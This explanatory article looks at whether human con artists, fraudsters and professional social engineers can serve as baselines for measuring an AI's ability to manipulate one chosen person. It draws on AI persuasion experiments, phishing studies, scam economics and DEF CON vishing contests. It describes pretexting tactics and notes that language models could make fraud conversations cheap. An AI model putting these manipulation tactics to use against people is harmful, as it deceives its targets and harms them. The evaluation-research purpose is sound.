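# Human con artists and professional social engineers as baselines for targeted influence

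## What a human baseline for targeted influence is

Targeted influence is an attempt to get one particular person to believe, reveal or do something. Con artists do this for a living, as do intelligence officers who recruit spies and security consultants whom companies pay to trick their own staff. People who study the risks of AI are interested in it because a language model that could do this work cheaply, thousands of times a day, would endanger almost anyone with a secret or a bank account. A human baseline is people's performance on a task, against which researchers measure an AI system's performance on the same task. It is hard to judge whether a model can do targeted influence without knowing how often skilled people succeed at it.

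Most research on AI persuasion has measured the average opinion of a large group rather than targeted influence. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The three experiments had 76,977 participants. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

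In February 2026 a man phoned the customer service department of Odido, a Dutch telecoms company. He claimed to be a colleague from IT with an urgent technical problem to fix, and he persuaded one employee to log in to a copy of the company's internal portal. The employee entered a username, password and two-factor code, according to IamExpat's *Odido breach* (2026). Odido blocked the account within an hour, but the hackers had already downloaded the customer records, according to NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people's data when hackers informed them* (2026). Dutch police consulted a voice expert and say the caller's voice was human, not AI. Human callers seem to be normal in this kind of attack. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) lists Google and Cisco among the companies that fell to similar calls, and reports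 that the best phone attackers do not use AI.

The caller's result comes from one employee, who did as he asked, so it is not an average. If that employee had hung up, the caller would have got nothing.

### Operators, targets and compliance

The operator is the person or AI system that makes the attempt, and the target is the person the operator tries to influence. Compliance means that the target does what the operator asked, whatever the target believes. Social psychologists use the term in a similar way. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in the research review *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request, and add that the target always recognises that somebody is urging a response. The Odido employee knew that a caller wanted them to log in, but not who the caller was or what the login would do. The definition doesn't require the target to know those things.

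Compliance and belief can each occur without the other. A clerk may suspect that something is wrong with a call but still reset the password because the caller sounds senior and the queue is long. Many people sincerely believe they should make a will but never do.

The definition of targeted influence doesn't specify the operator's methods, so it includes a doctor who honestly talks a frightened patient into an operation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), does distinguish between methods. It counts as persuasion any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour, and reserves the word manipulation for persuasion that works by getting around the person's ability to reason. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. The cases that matter for safety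 are those in which the target acts against their own interest or duty. In these cases the operator usually has to lie, most often by means of a pretext (an invented identity and a reason for the request).

### What the 2025 experiments measured

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with a model that had instructions to win them over to a set position, then rated the statements again. The participants could leave after two exchanges. Most stayed longer, and the average conversation ran to seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the mean rating afterwards in the group that talked to the persuasive model, minus the mean rating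 afterwards in the control group. Researchers call such a figure an average effect. (Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different individuals.)

These effects are large by the standards of political persuasion. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. When Hackenburg and colleagues returned a month later to participants who had talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Instructing models to argue with facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to use storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy the researchers tried.

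So the experiments are good evidence that AI can shift opinion. It is much harder to get from them to a statement about one chosen person, and part of the reason is mathematical. Write Y(1) for the rating that a certain person would give after the conversation, and Y(0) for the rating that the same person would give without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers, since the person either has the conversation or doesn't, and for this reason the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls it generally infeasible to recover the effect on an individual. Averages are easier, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

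E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The two terms on the right can come from two different groups of people, provided that people are assigned to the groups at random. This comparison gives the average effect but not the effect on each individual. An average effect of 9.4 points could mean that every participant moved by 9.4 points, or that one in ten moved by 94 points and the rest didn't move at all.

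The first rating, which each participant gave before the conversation, only partly solves this. People give slightly different answers when they answer the same question twice, and ten minutes of thinking about an issue can change someone's opinion without a persuader. Comparison with the control group can correct for such changes in the group as a whole, but not in any one member.

For political opinions, the picture of one person in ten leaping across the scale is admittedly far-fetched. Hackenburg and colleagues take their results as support for theories on which people respond to the same message in fairly similar ways. Responses to a request for a password, however, are usually lopsided, because each employee either hands it over or refuses. Even a perfectly measured average would then give only the share of people who comply, but an operator who has picked out one employee wants to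 know whether that employee will comply.

The researchers gave some of the models information about the person they were talking to, which raised the effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. The models had the participant's starting opinion, a short written explanation of it, and in some conditions nine further details such as age, education and party. A fraudster would want to know whom the target answers to, what the target is worried about this week, and how a normal request from a colleague sounds. The Odido caller used English IT jargon, and the police take this as a hint that he had worked in IT or knew help desks from the inside. The experiments show convincingly that demographic facts add little to a political argument. They did not test a pretext that an operator has built around somebody's job, so they don't establish that influence over one person is just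 mass persuasion done one person at a time.

### From opinions to acts

The experiments also measured opinions, whereas a social engineer needs the target to do something, such as give up a password. A year later, some of the same researchers studied how far opinions can stand in for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 people to support real petitions, and recorded both what participants thought of the petition and whether they signed it with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, participants who had talked to the persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group.

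But the versions of the AI that changed more opinions did not reliably collect more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions the most but gained the fewest signatures. Opinions seemed to change mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures seemed to come mostly from people who already did.

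Fifteen data points, or eight, are too few to rule out a moderate link, so the safer reading is that nobody has shown an opinion score to be a usable substitute for compliance. Signing a petition also carries little risk to the signer and does no harm, and many of the signers were already inclined to do it. An employee who gives a stranger access to a customer database takes a personal risk, exposes others to harm, and breaches a duty to the employer. The participants in all these studies had agreed to take part, were paid, and had no particular reason to be on their guard. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its 2025 experiments, notes that it is unclear whether people would sit through such conversations outside a survey.

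A model that moves political opinion by 9.4 points might get passwords from none of the people it calls, or from a third of them, and we can't infer which from the 9.4-point result.

### Someone, or this person

Stories about successful calls are closer to targeted influence, but they mislead in a different way, because the caller may have had many chances. The Odido caller rang the company several times before the call that worked. In August 2026 an attacker phoned several employees of ReliaQuest (2026), a security company, each time using the name of a real member of its security staff. One employee entered a password on a fake login page and approved the prompt on their phone. ReliaQuest says the attacker saw a dashboard but could open nothing on it and soon lost the connection. It did not much matter to the attacker which employee gave in. An operator who can keep calling until somebody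 gives in has a far easier job than one with a fixed target, meaning a person named in advance whom the operator may not swap for someone easier.

A successful call does not always take much skill. The cleaning-products company Clorox has sued Cognizant, which ran its service desk. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply By Asking* (2025) reports that the lawsuit contains transcripts in which a caller mentions having no password and the agent offers to provide one without checking who is calling. If the allegations are true, the calls show how poorly the service desk verified callers and almost nothing about the caller's skill. Matching that caller's record would therefore be little evidence of an AI system's skill.

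News reports also leave out failed attempts, such as a call that fails because the employee says "I'll call you back" and does. A baseline requires a success rate, which cannot be calculated without a count of the attempts.

### Where a yardstick could come from

A usable human baseline needs a detailed description of the people tested and the conditions they worked under. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the human version of the test, their fields of expertise (if the developer calls them experts), what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. A similar standard for targeted influence would cover how practised the operators were, how long they had, whether they could choose their targets, and what the targets stood to lose. The choice of people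 alone can change the baseline considerably, so *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used several grades of human persuader, from random crowd workers to world-champion debaters.

No ethics board would allow researchers to measure this baseline directly by hiring the best con artists available, giving them a random sample of the public, and counting their successes. Akbulut and colleagues make the same point about their own work, saying that researchers cannot defend doing real harm to participants and so have to settle for mild stand-ins. The baseline therefore has to come from the records of people who work as con artists or social engineers.

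Security testers are a candidate because companies permit them to deceive employees and want to know who fell for it, so failed attempts are counted along with successful ones. Fraudsters take real money from people who have good reason to keep it, on a larger scale than any experiment could. Intelligence recruiters come closest to working on a fixed target, since an officer may court one official for months or years when that official's duty is to refuse. Nobody kept these groups' records to measure skill at influence, and even calculating a success rate from them takes some care.

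The rates matter for inability arguments about AI. An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if its developer removed every restriction (*Safety Cases*, 2024). Developers support this claim by showing that the system fails at test tasks that stand in for the real harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) therefore requires them to justify the threshold at which performance on those tasks becomes worrying. There is no agreed threshold for targeted influence, and the success rate of skilled people is the natural place to look for one.

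## How to read a success rate

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and what counts as an attempt can change the rate a hundredfold. Suppose a fraudster messages 1,000 strangers. Fifty (5%) reply, ten of those fifty (20%) continue past the first exchange, and one of those ten (10%) pays. A series of stages like this, with people dropping out at each, is called a funnel.

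The fraudster has found one victim per 1,000 contacts, a rate of 0.1%. That victim is also 2% of the people who replied and 10% of the people who continued. The fraudster could correctly quote any of these figures as "the success rate". The 0.1% depends mostly on how people react to a message from a stranger. The 10% is closer to a measure of conversational skill, but only with people who had already shown twice that they were willing to listen.

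*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) measures both how often employees clicked on phishing emails and how often they then did something dangerous. The company it studied sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Such emails try to trick the reader into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. For 4.14% of the emails, they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website, so about 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. Over the whole study, 32.1% of employees clicked at least once and 25.4% did something dangerous at least once.

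The same experiment can support a success rate of 4%, 25% or 73%. The 73% is probably too high, because the company couldn't see when somebody opened an attachment and then changed their mind. The other two may also be a little high, because nobody checked whether the passwords employees entered were real.

### What the operator asked, and how

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a similar study with 19,789 employees of UCSD Health, a large healthcare provider in California. They used ten emails and counted a click on the link as a failure. The failure rate was 1.8% for an email about the recipient's Outlook password and 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. The employer and the request were the same in both cases, so a different pretext was enough to raise the rate 17-fold. An average over all ten emails would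 mainly reflect which emails the testers chose.

Success rates also depend on the size of the request. An employee sees no harm in clicking a link, whereas the harm in transferring life savings is obvious. Even when the next step was as modest as entering a password, more than a quarter of the recorded clickers in the study by Lain and colleagues did not take it. Click rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people will agree to something that visibly hurts them.

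Comparisons between two small rates can sound more dramatic than they are. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts the median click rate in simulated attacks by phone and text message 40% above the rate by email. The medians are 2% and 1.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, so the difference is 0.6 percentage points. In the UCSD Health study, the click rates for most pairs of emails differed by more than that. The phone and text median also comes from only 35 campaigns.

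An operator is more likely to succeed the longer they keep trying. At UCSD Health, 9.7% of employees had clicked on a bad link after one month, and 56% had after eight. A con artist who spends months on one person also gets many attempts, so a rate per relationship will normally be far higher than a rate per message, even if the con artist is no more skilled than the person who wrote the message.

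How much forewarning helps depends on when it comes. Employees in both studies knew that their employer sometimes sent test emails. Ho and colleagues found that training people who had clicked lowered failure rates by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and that how recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference. A warning at the top of the email helped much more. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the two-thirds of participants whose fake emails carried a warning clicked on about 3.5% of them, while the rest clicked on about 10%. The overall figure of 5.67% averages the two groups, so the 10% rate is the relevant one for an attacker whose email gets past the filters without a warning.

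### One of 200 employees, or one in particular

Let p be the chance that any one person complies, and let n be the number of people the operator tries. If the attempts are independent, everybody refuses with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 3% and n = 200, an operator who needs a password from any one employee of a 200-person company has about a 99.8% chance of getting it, and a better than even chance after trying 23 people. An operator who needs a particular employee's password and has only one try has a 3% chance. The two operators may be equally skilled and use the same pretext. So even if the testers got in, nearly every employee may have refused.

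Even the 3% is right for the named employee only if we know nothing else about that person. Suppose 20 of the 200 employees would comply 30% of the time and the other 180 never would. The average is still 3%. An operator who can choose any target and can recognise the 20 will succeed in 30% of attempts, while an operator whose fixed target is one of the 180 will always fail. Operators usually have a fixed target because of what that person knows or controls, which is no reason to expect the person to be among the 20. Such people may well be more careful than average.

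The 99.8% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but they rarely are, because employees of one company tend to hear the same pretext. For example, a pretext might have a one in ten chance of fitting how the company works, with 30% of employees complying if it fits and none if it doesn't. The average success rate is still 3%, but the chance of at least one success among 200 people drops from 99.8% to about 10%.

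Employees also report suspicious emails. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing email went to 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. The security team could then block the email before many others had read it. Earlier failures can also help the operator. A caller who has failed six times may have learned the names of the IT staff and the login system, which would make the seventh call more convincing.

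### Why a fraudster might want most people to say no

Many fraudsters have sent emails in which a stranger, often from Nigeria, offers a share of a hidden fortune. Most readers recognise the story at once, but Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, argues that its implausibility is useful to the fraudster. Fraudsters can mostly choose their targets, which may explain why they use such a well-known story.

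Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence that somebody has to write. Herley calls a person viable if the fraudster would end up with that person's money. Someone who replies, uses up the fraudster's time and then backs out is a false positive, much like a healthy patient whose test comes back positive. Let d be the share of viable people, G the net gain from a viable person and C the cost of the effort wasted on anyone else. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C, which rearranges to:

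d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a victim is worth $1,000 to a fraudster and each failed correspondence costs $20 in labour. A believable first email gets 1,000 replies, and ten of those people eventually pay. The fraudster gains $10,000 but wastes $19,800 on the other 990, for a loss of $9,800. An absurd first email gets only 50 replies, and five of those people pay. The fraudster gains $5,000 and wastes $900, for a profit of $4,100. The absurd email also raises the success rate per reply from 1% to 10%, although the fraudster is no better at persuading anybody.

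Herley's model also implies that fraudsters leave many viable people alone. Suppose a fraudster can pick out the viable person from a random pair (one viable, one not) 90% of the time, and a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. If a tenth of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of the viable people. If only a hundredth is viable, the best strategy is to pursue 34% of them, and the number of victims falls by a factor of about 24. The fraudster looks for the victims who are easiest to find, not simply the rich. Herley points out that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is no sure way to make money.

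The logic seems sound to the extent that handling replies takes a lot of effort and gullible people are hard to spot in any other way. There is little evidence that real fraudsters reason like this or found the same solution by trial and error. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country, but these figures don't show which emails earn money. Herley also has to guess what share of people are viable targets, and suggests one in 10,000 or fewer.

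Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls the lack of data on success rates perhaps the weakest point of the argument. It offers a more mundane explanation: beginners send most of these emails because the format is cheap and has worked before, while a few less clichéd emails may do better. Deciding between the two explanations would require a fraudster's financial records for both kinds of email, sent to similar lists of people.

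The argument also depends on C, the cost of conversation. If C is zero, it is worth pursuing everybody as long as there are any viable victims. A language model that wrote the replies would push C towards zero, and a fraudster using it could then send a believable first email. That fraudster would have more victims than today's fraudsters but a lower success rate per reply. A deliberately unbelievable first email is useless against a fixed target, since putting the target off ends the attempt.

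### The same average from different people

The 9.4-point average in the political experiments could have come from a small change in everyone or a large one in a few. A persuader with a positive average effect may also have moved some people the other way. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) gives a medical example in which a drug raises the survival rate from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 would have lived without the drug, 450 would die even with it and 250 owe their lives to it. The same rates would result if the drug saved 350 people and killed 100.

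To tell a small change in everyone from a large change in a few, researchers need the full spread of answers and not just the mean. One useful measure is the quantile treatment effect, which *Causal Inference* (2025) defines as the difference between the same quantile of the outcomes with and without the treatment:

Q_Y(1)(τ) − Q_Y(0)(τ)

Here τ is a position in the ranking, so τ = 0.5 is the median. Suppose everyone in the control group ends at 0 and the average effect is 5 points. If persuasion moves everyone by 5 points, the difference is 5 at both the median and the 97th percentile. If it moves 5% of people from 0 to 100 and leaves the rest at 0, the difference is 0 at the median and 100 at the 97th percentile.

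Real answers are messier than this, and the method can miss changes altogether because it compares positions in two rankings, not the same people under two conditions. If half the participants swapped opinions with the other half, the spread would look the same as before.

Researchers can also measure the average effect within a subgroup, such as people under 30, to learn who the movers are. Gelman and colleagues estimate that this takes 16 times the sample needed for the overall effect, under some reasonable assumptions. Testing the same person with and without the persuasion doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people can't unhear an argument, so the order of the two conditions affects the result.

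Hardly anyone volunteers a password to a stranger, so practically everyone who complies with a request for one does so because of the operator. But a 5% success rate could mean either that everyone has a 5% chance of giving in or that the same 5% of people give in every time. Repeated attempts on the same people help to distinguish these possibilities.

The eight phishing emails that Lain and colleagues studied help show whether the same employees click each time. If they did, only 5.67% of the workforce would have clicked at least once. If every employee had had the same independent chance of clicking each time, the figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0567)^8, or about 37%. The actual figure was 32.1%, and part of the gap between 32.1% and 37% arises because only some employees saw warnings. Vulnerability to ordinary phishing therefore seems to be spread widely across the workforce, which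 increases the risk to a fixed target whom an operator can approach repeatedly.

### Failures and victims that go unreported

Researchers who study real fraud usually have only the reported cases, unlike employers that test their own staff. Suppose fraudsters contact 10,000 people and 100 of them pay, a success rate of 1%. Ten of the victims report the fraud to the authorities, as do 40 of the 9,900 people who didn't pay. Ten of the 50 reports involve a loss, so the fraud appears to work 20% of the time. This rate is too high because victims in this example were about 25 times as likely to report as people who didn't pay. If embarrassment made victims less likely to report than other people, the rate would be too low.

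Operators' accounts of their own careers tend to overstate their success rates. A con artist selling a book or a security consultant selling a service has little reason to list the calls that failed.

Most people don't report attempts, even when reporting is easy. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues could report suspicious messages with a button in their email program, but reported about 9% of the fake emails. Among those who did something dangerous and saw no training page telling them so, only 6% reported the email straight away.

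Nobody knows how much fraud goes unreported. Americans aged 60 and over told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that they had lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025. The FTC thinks the true figure could be anywhere from $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, or 4.5 to 40 times the reported losses, depending on the estimation method (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

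The FTC says underreporting is poorly understood, particularly for large losses, which make up most of the total. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that 6% of older victims reported losing $100,000 or more, but they account for 70% of the money. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates that Americans of all ages lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, compared with $20.8 billion reported to the FBI.

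Better estimates of the losses would still not give a success rate. Losses are sums of money, and one pensioner who loses everything can add more to the total than hundreds of people who each lose a little. The total also leaves out the people whom fraudsters approached without success.

### What a small test can rule out

An operator who succeeds 3% of the time has a 40% chance of failing 30 times in a row, so 30 straight refusals don't prove that an operator can't do the job. As calculated above, the same operator would be almost certain to fool at least one of 200 unconnected people.

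If the true success rate were 9.5%, 30 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05. That rate is the upper 95% bound, and higher rates are hard to reconcile with 30 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the bound well, giving 10% here. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a new operation. A tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the bound down to 1%.

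A single success is weak evidence of great skill. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. Even that holds only if someone decided to count the attempt before knowing its outcome, which is never true of a call that became famous because it worked.

The upper bound is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as a precaution can backfire when they feed into later calculations. A company of 200 people that used the 10% bound would plan for 20 victims per attack, based on a test that found none. The paper recommends combining the result with other knowledge, which here could include how similar operators have done elsewhere.

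All these bounds assume that the attempts are independent. If a tester makes 30 calls to one company with the same pretext, and the pretext contains an obvious mistake, the 30 refusals are closer to one failure than to 30 independent failures. The tester's success rate with a better pretext could be well above 10%.

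## Professional social engineers: penetration tests and phone contests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation to find its weaknesses. Many of these tests include social engineering, which means getting information or access by deceiving people instead of attacking machines. IBM's *X-Force Red offensive security services*, for example, include phishing emails, deceptive phone calls (vishing) and deception in person. Testers' records ought to be a much better source of success rates than crime reports, because testers can count refusals as well as successes.

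### How an authorised test runs

The tester and the client first agree on whom the tester may approach, when, by what means, and what the tester may ask for. The tester then researches the company, chooses a pretext and makes contact. Breach Craft's *Vishing (Voice Phishing)* describes a kind of phone test in which the employee's phone may show the number of the company's own IT department, a known supplier or an executive. If the employee refuses, the caller applies more pressure, for example by mentioning a manager's name or a deadline. The tester then records what the employee disclosed or did. An employee may comply on the first request or only on the fourth, and these are quite different results even though both count as successes.

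Some of the rules make a tester's job easier than a criminal's. A tester doesn't risk prison, and the client may provide a staff list or let the fake emails through its spam filter. Other rules make the job harder. Testers usually have days or weeks, not months, and they aren't supposed to use threats or bribes or involve employees' families. They also can't switch to another company if the client is well defended, but if one employee refuses, they can usually try another.

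### The DEF CON contests

Clients rarely want the results of these tests made public, but a contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas, has produced detailed accounts of live calls to real companies. Social-Engineer's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016) covers the seventh contest. The organisers picked 14 contestants from more than 150 applicants and randomly assigned each of them one of 14 information security companies, including Cisco, IBM and Symantec. The organisers had asked companies to volunteer, but none did, so the companies didn't know about the contest in advance. A few contestants tested security for a living, but many had never made a deceptive call before.

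Each contestant had three weeks to research the company, using only public sources such as search engines, social media and satellite images. At the conference they sat in a soundproof booth in front of an audience and had 25 minutes to make as many calls as they liked. They could fake their caller ID. Three judges awarded points for 30 items of information, or "flags". Contestants earned 8 points for finding out by phone whether the company had a cafeteria, 16 for finding out the version of its web browser, and 26 for getting an employee to open a web address. They earned half as much for items they had found in their research.

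The rules banned requests for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers, as well as threats. The judges interrupted one call because they thought the pretext had badly frightened the employee, then told the contestant to ring back and put things right. According to Pindrop, a voice security company, Chris Hadnagy, one of the organisers, said of an earlier contest that they look for questions "very close to the line, not too personal or too destructive". So the contest measures success at small requests. An employee who names the company's pest controller helps a future intruder a little, but gives away far less than the Odido employee did.

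The contestants completed 160 calls and scored 4,352 points on them, against 1,698 for their research. Between them they obtained every applicable item at least once, which is likely over so many calls even if few employees would answer any one question. The three most common were how long the employee had worked there, whether there was a cafeteria, and the employee's working hours. Two contestants got nothing from their calls because nobody picked up the phone. (The organisers also write that all the contestants obtained flags, which can only be true if their research counts.)

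The scores are a poor measure of how often people comply, because contestants could collect points for the same item from several employees. A contestant who got three employees to open the web address earned 78 points, whether the contestant had asked three people or thirty. Getting one receptionist to answer ten minor questions could earn just as many. The organisers ranked the companies by points but did not publish how many employees refused. A company also did well in the ranking if its contestant was unskilled or its staff had gone home. The organisers acknowledge that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is less secure.

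The fourteen contestants had 25 minutes each, or 350 minutes in total, so a completed call lasted at most about 2.2 minutes on average. It earned an average of 27 points, about as much as getting one employee to open the web address. Calls this short leave little time to build trust, so the contest is a poor model of a con that takes weeks.

### What the best callers had in common

According to the judges, the most successful contestants had researched the company thoroughly, knew its internal vocabulary and arrived with more phone numbers than they needed. They built rapport quickly, moved from harmless questions to sensitive ones, and changed their approach when a call was going badly. They were also persistent. One contestant who couldn't reach anybody kept raising the last digit of the phone number until someone answered. The weakest contestants didn't make clear who they were or why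 they were calling, and gave up at the slightest resistance.

These are plausible observations from experienced people, but the same judges assessed the callers' skill and awarded the points, so the assessments and the scores are not independent. Preparation and persistence also raise the number of attempts. A contestant with forty phone numbers will speak to more people than one with five, and can score higher without being more persuasive.

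The previous year's contest gives some reason to doubt that the average contestant was especially skilled. Four of the 14 contestants failed to turn up, and the organisers drew two replacements at random from volunteers in the audience. The replacements had some extra time to read the research on their companies, and both scored close to the average of 564 points (Fincher and Hadnagy, 2015, *The DEF CON 23 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report*). They were only two people, and the audience at a hacking conference is hardly typical of the public. Still, an AI system that matched the average contestant would have done about as well as these volunteers. The scores varied widely, so the best callers may be much better.

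Fincher and Hadnagy also describe an accidental test of caller ID faking, a standard professional trick. That year a coin toss decided whether each contestant could use it, and only one of the four highest scorers had won the toss. The organisers suggest that a fake number may increase the caller's confidence more than the employee's willingness to help. With only 12 callers, though, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* ran ten phone scams on 3,000 people at a university without telling them beforehand, and found that a faked caller ID made people significantly more likely to reveal their social security number. People may check the number more carefully when the request is more alarming.

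Employees also warned each other. In 2015, staff at one company readily opened the web address during the first few calls, then began to refuse. In 2016, another company sent all its staff a bulletin saying it was under attack from DEF CON. A contestant's early and late calls are therefore not directly comparable.

Contestants earned about 45 points per completed call against telecoms companies in 2015, and 27 against security companies in 2016. This doesn't show that the security companies' staff were harder to fool, because the contestants were different people and the organisers consider statistical comparisons between years inappropriate. Outsiders can't recheck the judging because the organisers banned recordings, which require both parties' consent under Nevada law. In 2024, when an AI caller also took part, two academics listened in to collect data, according to IT Brew's *DEF CON's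 vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024).

### Students with a script

Experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands do give a rate per person. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four students phoned 48 of the university's researchers. Using the same script, the students claimed that the researcher's computer was sending out spam and asked the researcher to fix this by downloading and running a program from an unfamiliar website. Of the 26 researchers who received no warning, 12 complied (46%).

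The other 22 had received a leaflet about scams by email and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests. One of the 11 who had received them a week earlier complied (9%), compared with six of the 11 who had received them two weeks earlier (55%). Bullée and colleagues conclude that such warnings work only for a short time.

The groups are too small for the exact figures to be reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the unwarned group runs from about 29% to 65%, and one more success in the one-week group would have doubled its rate. The researchers picked departments at random to receive the warning, but they counted anyone who couldn't remember receiving it as unwarned. People who read and remember a leaflet about scams may be more careful to begin with, so part of the difference between 9% and 46% may not be due to the leaflet.

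The University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) summarises his doctoral thesis, which covers larger samples. Among 92 people who got the phone call, 40% of those who had not been warned complied, compared with 17.2% of those who had. In another experiment, a stranger visited 162 employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. Of those who had not been warned, 58.6% handed them over, compared with 37.0% of those who had.

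Hardly anybody expects to comply with such requests. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands in which none thought they would install software for a stranger who phoned, and 3% thought they would hand over their key. Surveys of how people expect to react cannot replace real attempts.

The phone callers were bachelor's students in their early twenties, so their results are a poor baseline for professionals. They couldn't choose their words or their targets, and 40% of unwarned people did as they asked. The experiment found no significant difference between the four callers, but with a dozen calls each, it could have detected only a very large one. An AI system that reached 40% under the same conditions would have matched a competent reader of a good script. None of these experiments gave experts and students the same targets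 and the same goal, so they can't show what professional skill adds.

The third experiment did isolate one element of a targeted attack. Bullée, Montoya Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Spear Phishing in Organisations Explained*, emailed 593 employees to ask for personal information. Half of them, chosen at random, got an email with a personalised opening, which made it spear phishing (a deceptive message written for a particular person or small group). The general email worked on 19% of people and the personalised one on 29%. That one opening sentence raised compliance by half, whereas personal details added less than half a point on average to the persuasive effect of political chatbots. A greeting that fits the recipient makes the sender seem more genuine, which matters a great deal when the operator is lying about who they are.

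### How much a warning helps

The Twente figures seem to conflict with the UCSD Health study, where training barely lowered failure rates. Timing may explain much of the difference, since a warning seems to work best when the target sees it shortly before deciding. The Twente leaflet seemed to help after one week but not after two, and an employee at UCSD Health might have completed the annual course months earlier. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the warnings that worked well appeared on the suspicious email itself.

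The kind of warning matters too. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (2020), a review that pools earlier experiments, found that some interventions are highly effective and others do nothing. Interventions worked better when they were more intensive and when they had a narrower focus. The Twente leaflet dealt specifically with scams and asked employees to verify requests, whereas an annual security course covers everything from passwords to lost laptops.

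Researchers have to specify what the targets knew when they report a human baseline. In the Twente phone experiment, the same script from the same kind of caller was more than twice as effective on people who had not been warned. If researchers compared a human who called unwarned employees with an AI that called warned ones, the human would appear more than twice as effective even if the two were equally persuasive.

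### What professionals write about

The Twente group also studied how social engineers describe their own work. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* takes 74 attack scenarios from four books by social engineers, splits each into single exchanges between operator and target, and records which principles of persuasion the operator used. Operators used authority, for example by posing as a senior manager or an official, considerably more often than any other principle. Most exchanges that used any of these principles used only one.

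But in the group's own experiments, claiming authority had no effect on whether people complied. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the scenarios are all successful attacks. If professionals claimed authority in 60% of their attempts and it made no difference, it would still appear in about 60% of their successes. Finding out whether it works would require knowing how often it appears in their failures. The experiments are weaker evidence against authority than they may seem, since an experimenter may play a senior official less convincingly than someone with years of practice. Fincher and Hadnagy, who have listened to many such calls, thought that callers who used authority sparingly did very well with it.

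### Figures from companies that sell tests

Security companies have far more data than universities do, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Positive Technologies, which sells penetration tests, published results from ten projects in 2016 and 2017. *Positive Technologies Social Engineering Report* (Sjouwerman, 2018), a post on the blog of KnowBe4, which sells security training, gives the main figures. The testers sent 3,332 messages, and 17% of them would have let an attacker take over the employee's computer. 27% of recipients of an email with a phishing link clicked it. Messages from invented companies did much worse than messages that seemed to come from a real person at a real company (11% against 33%). Some employees tried 30 or 40 times to open a malicious file or log in to a fake site.

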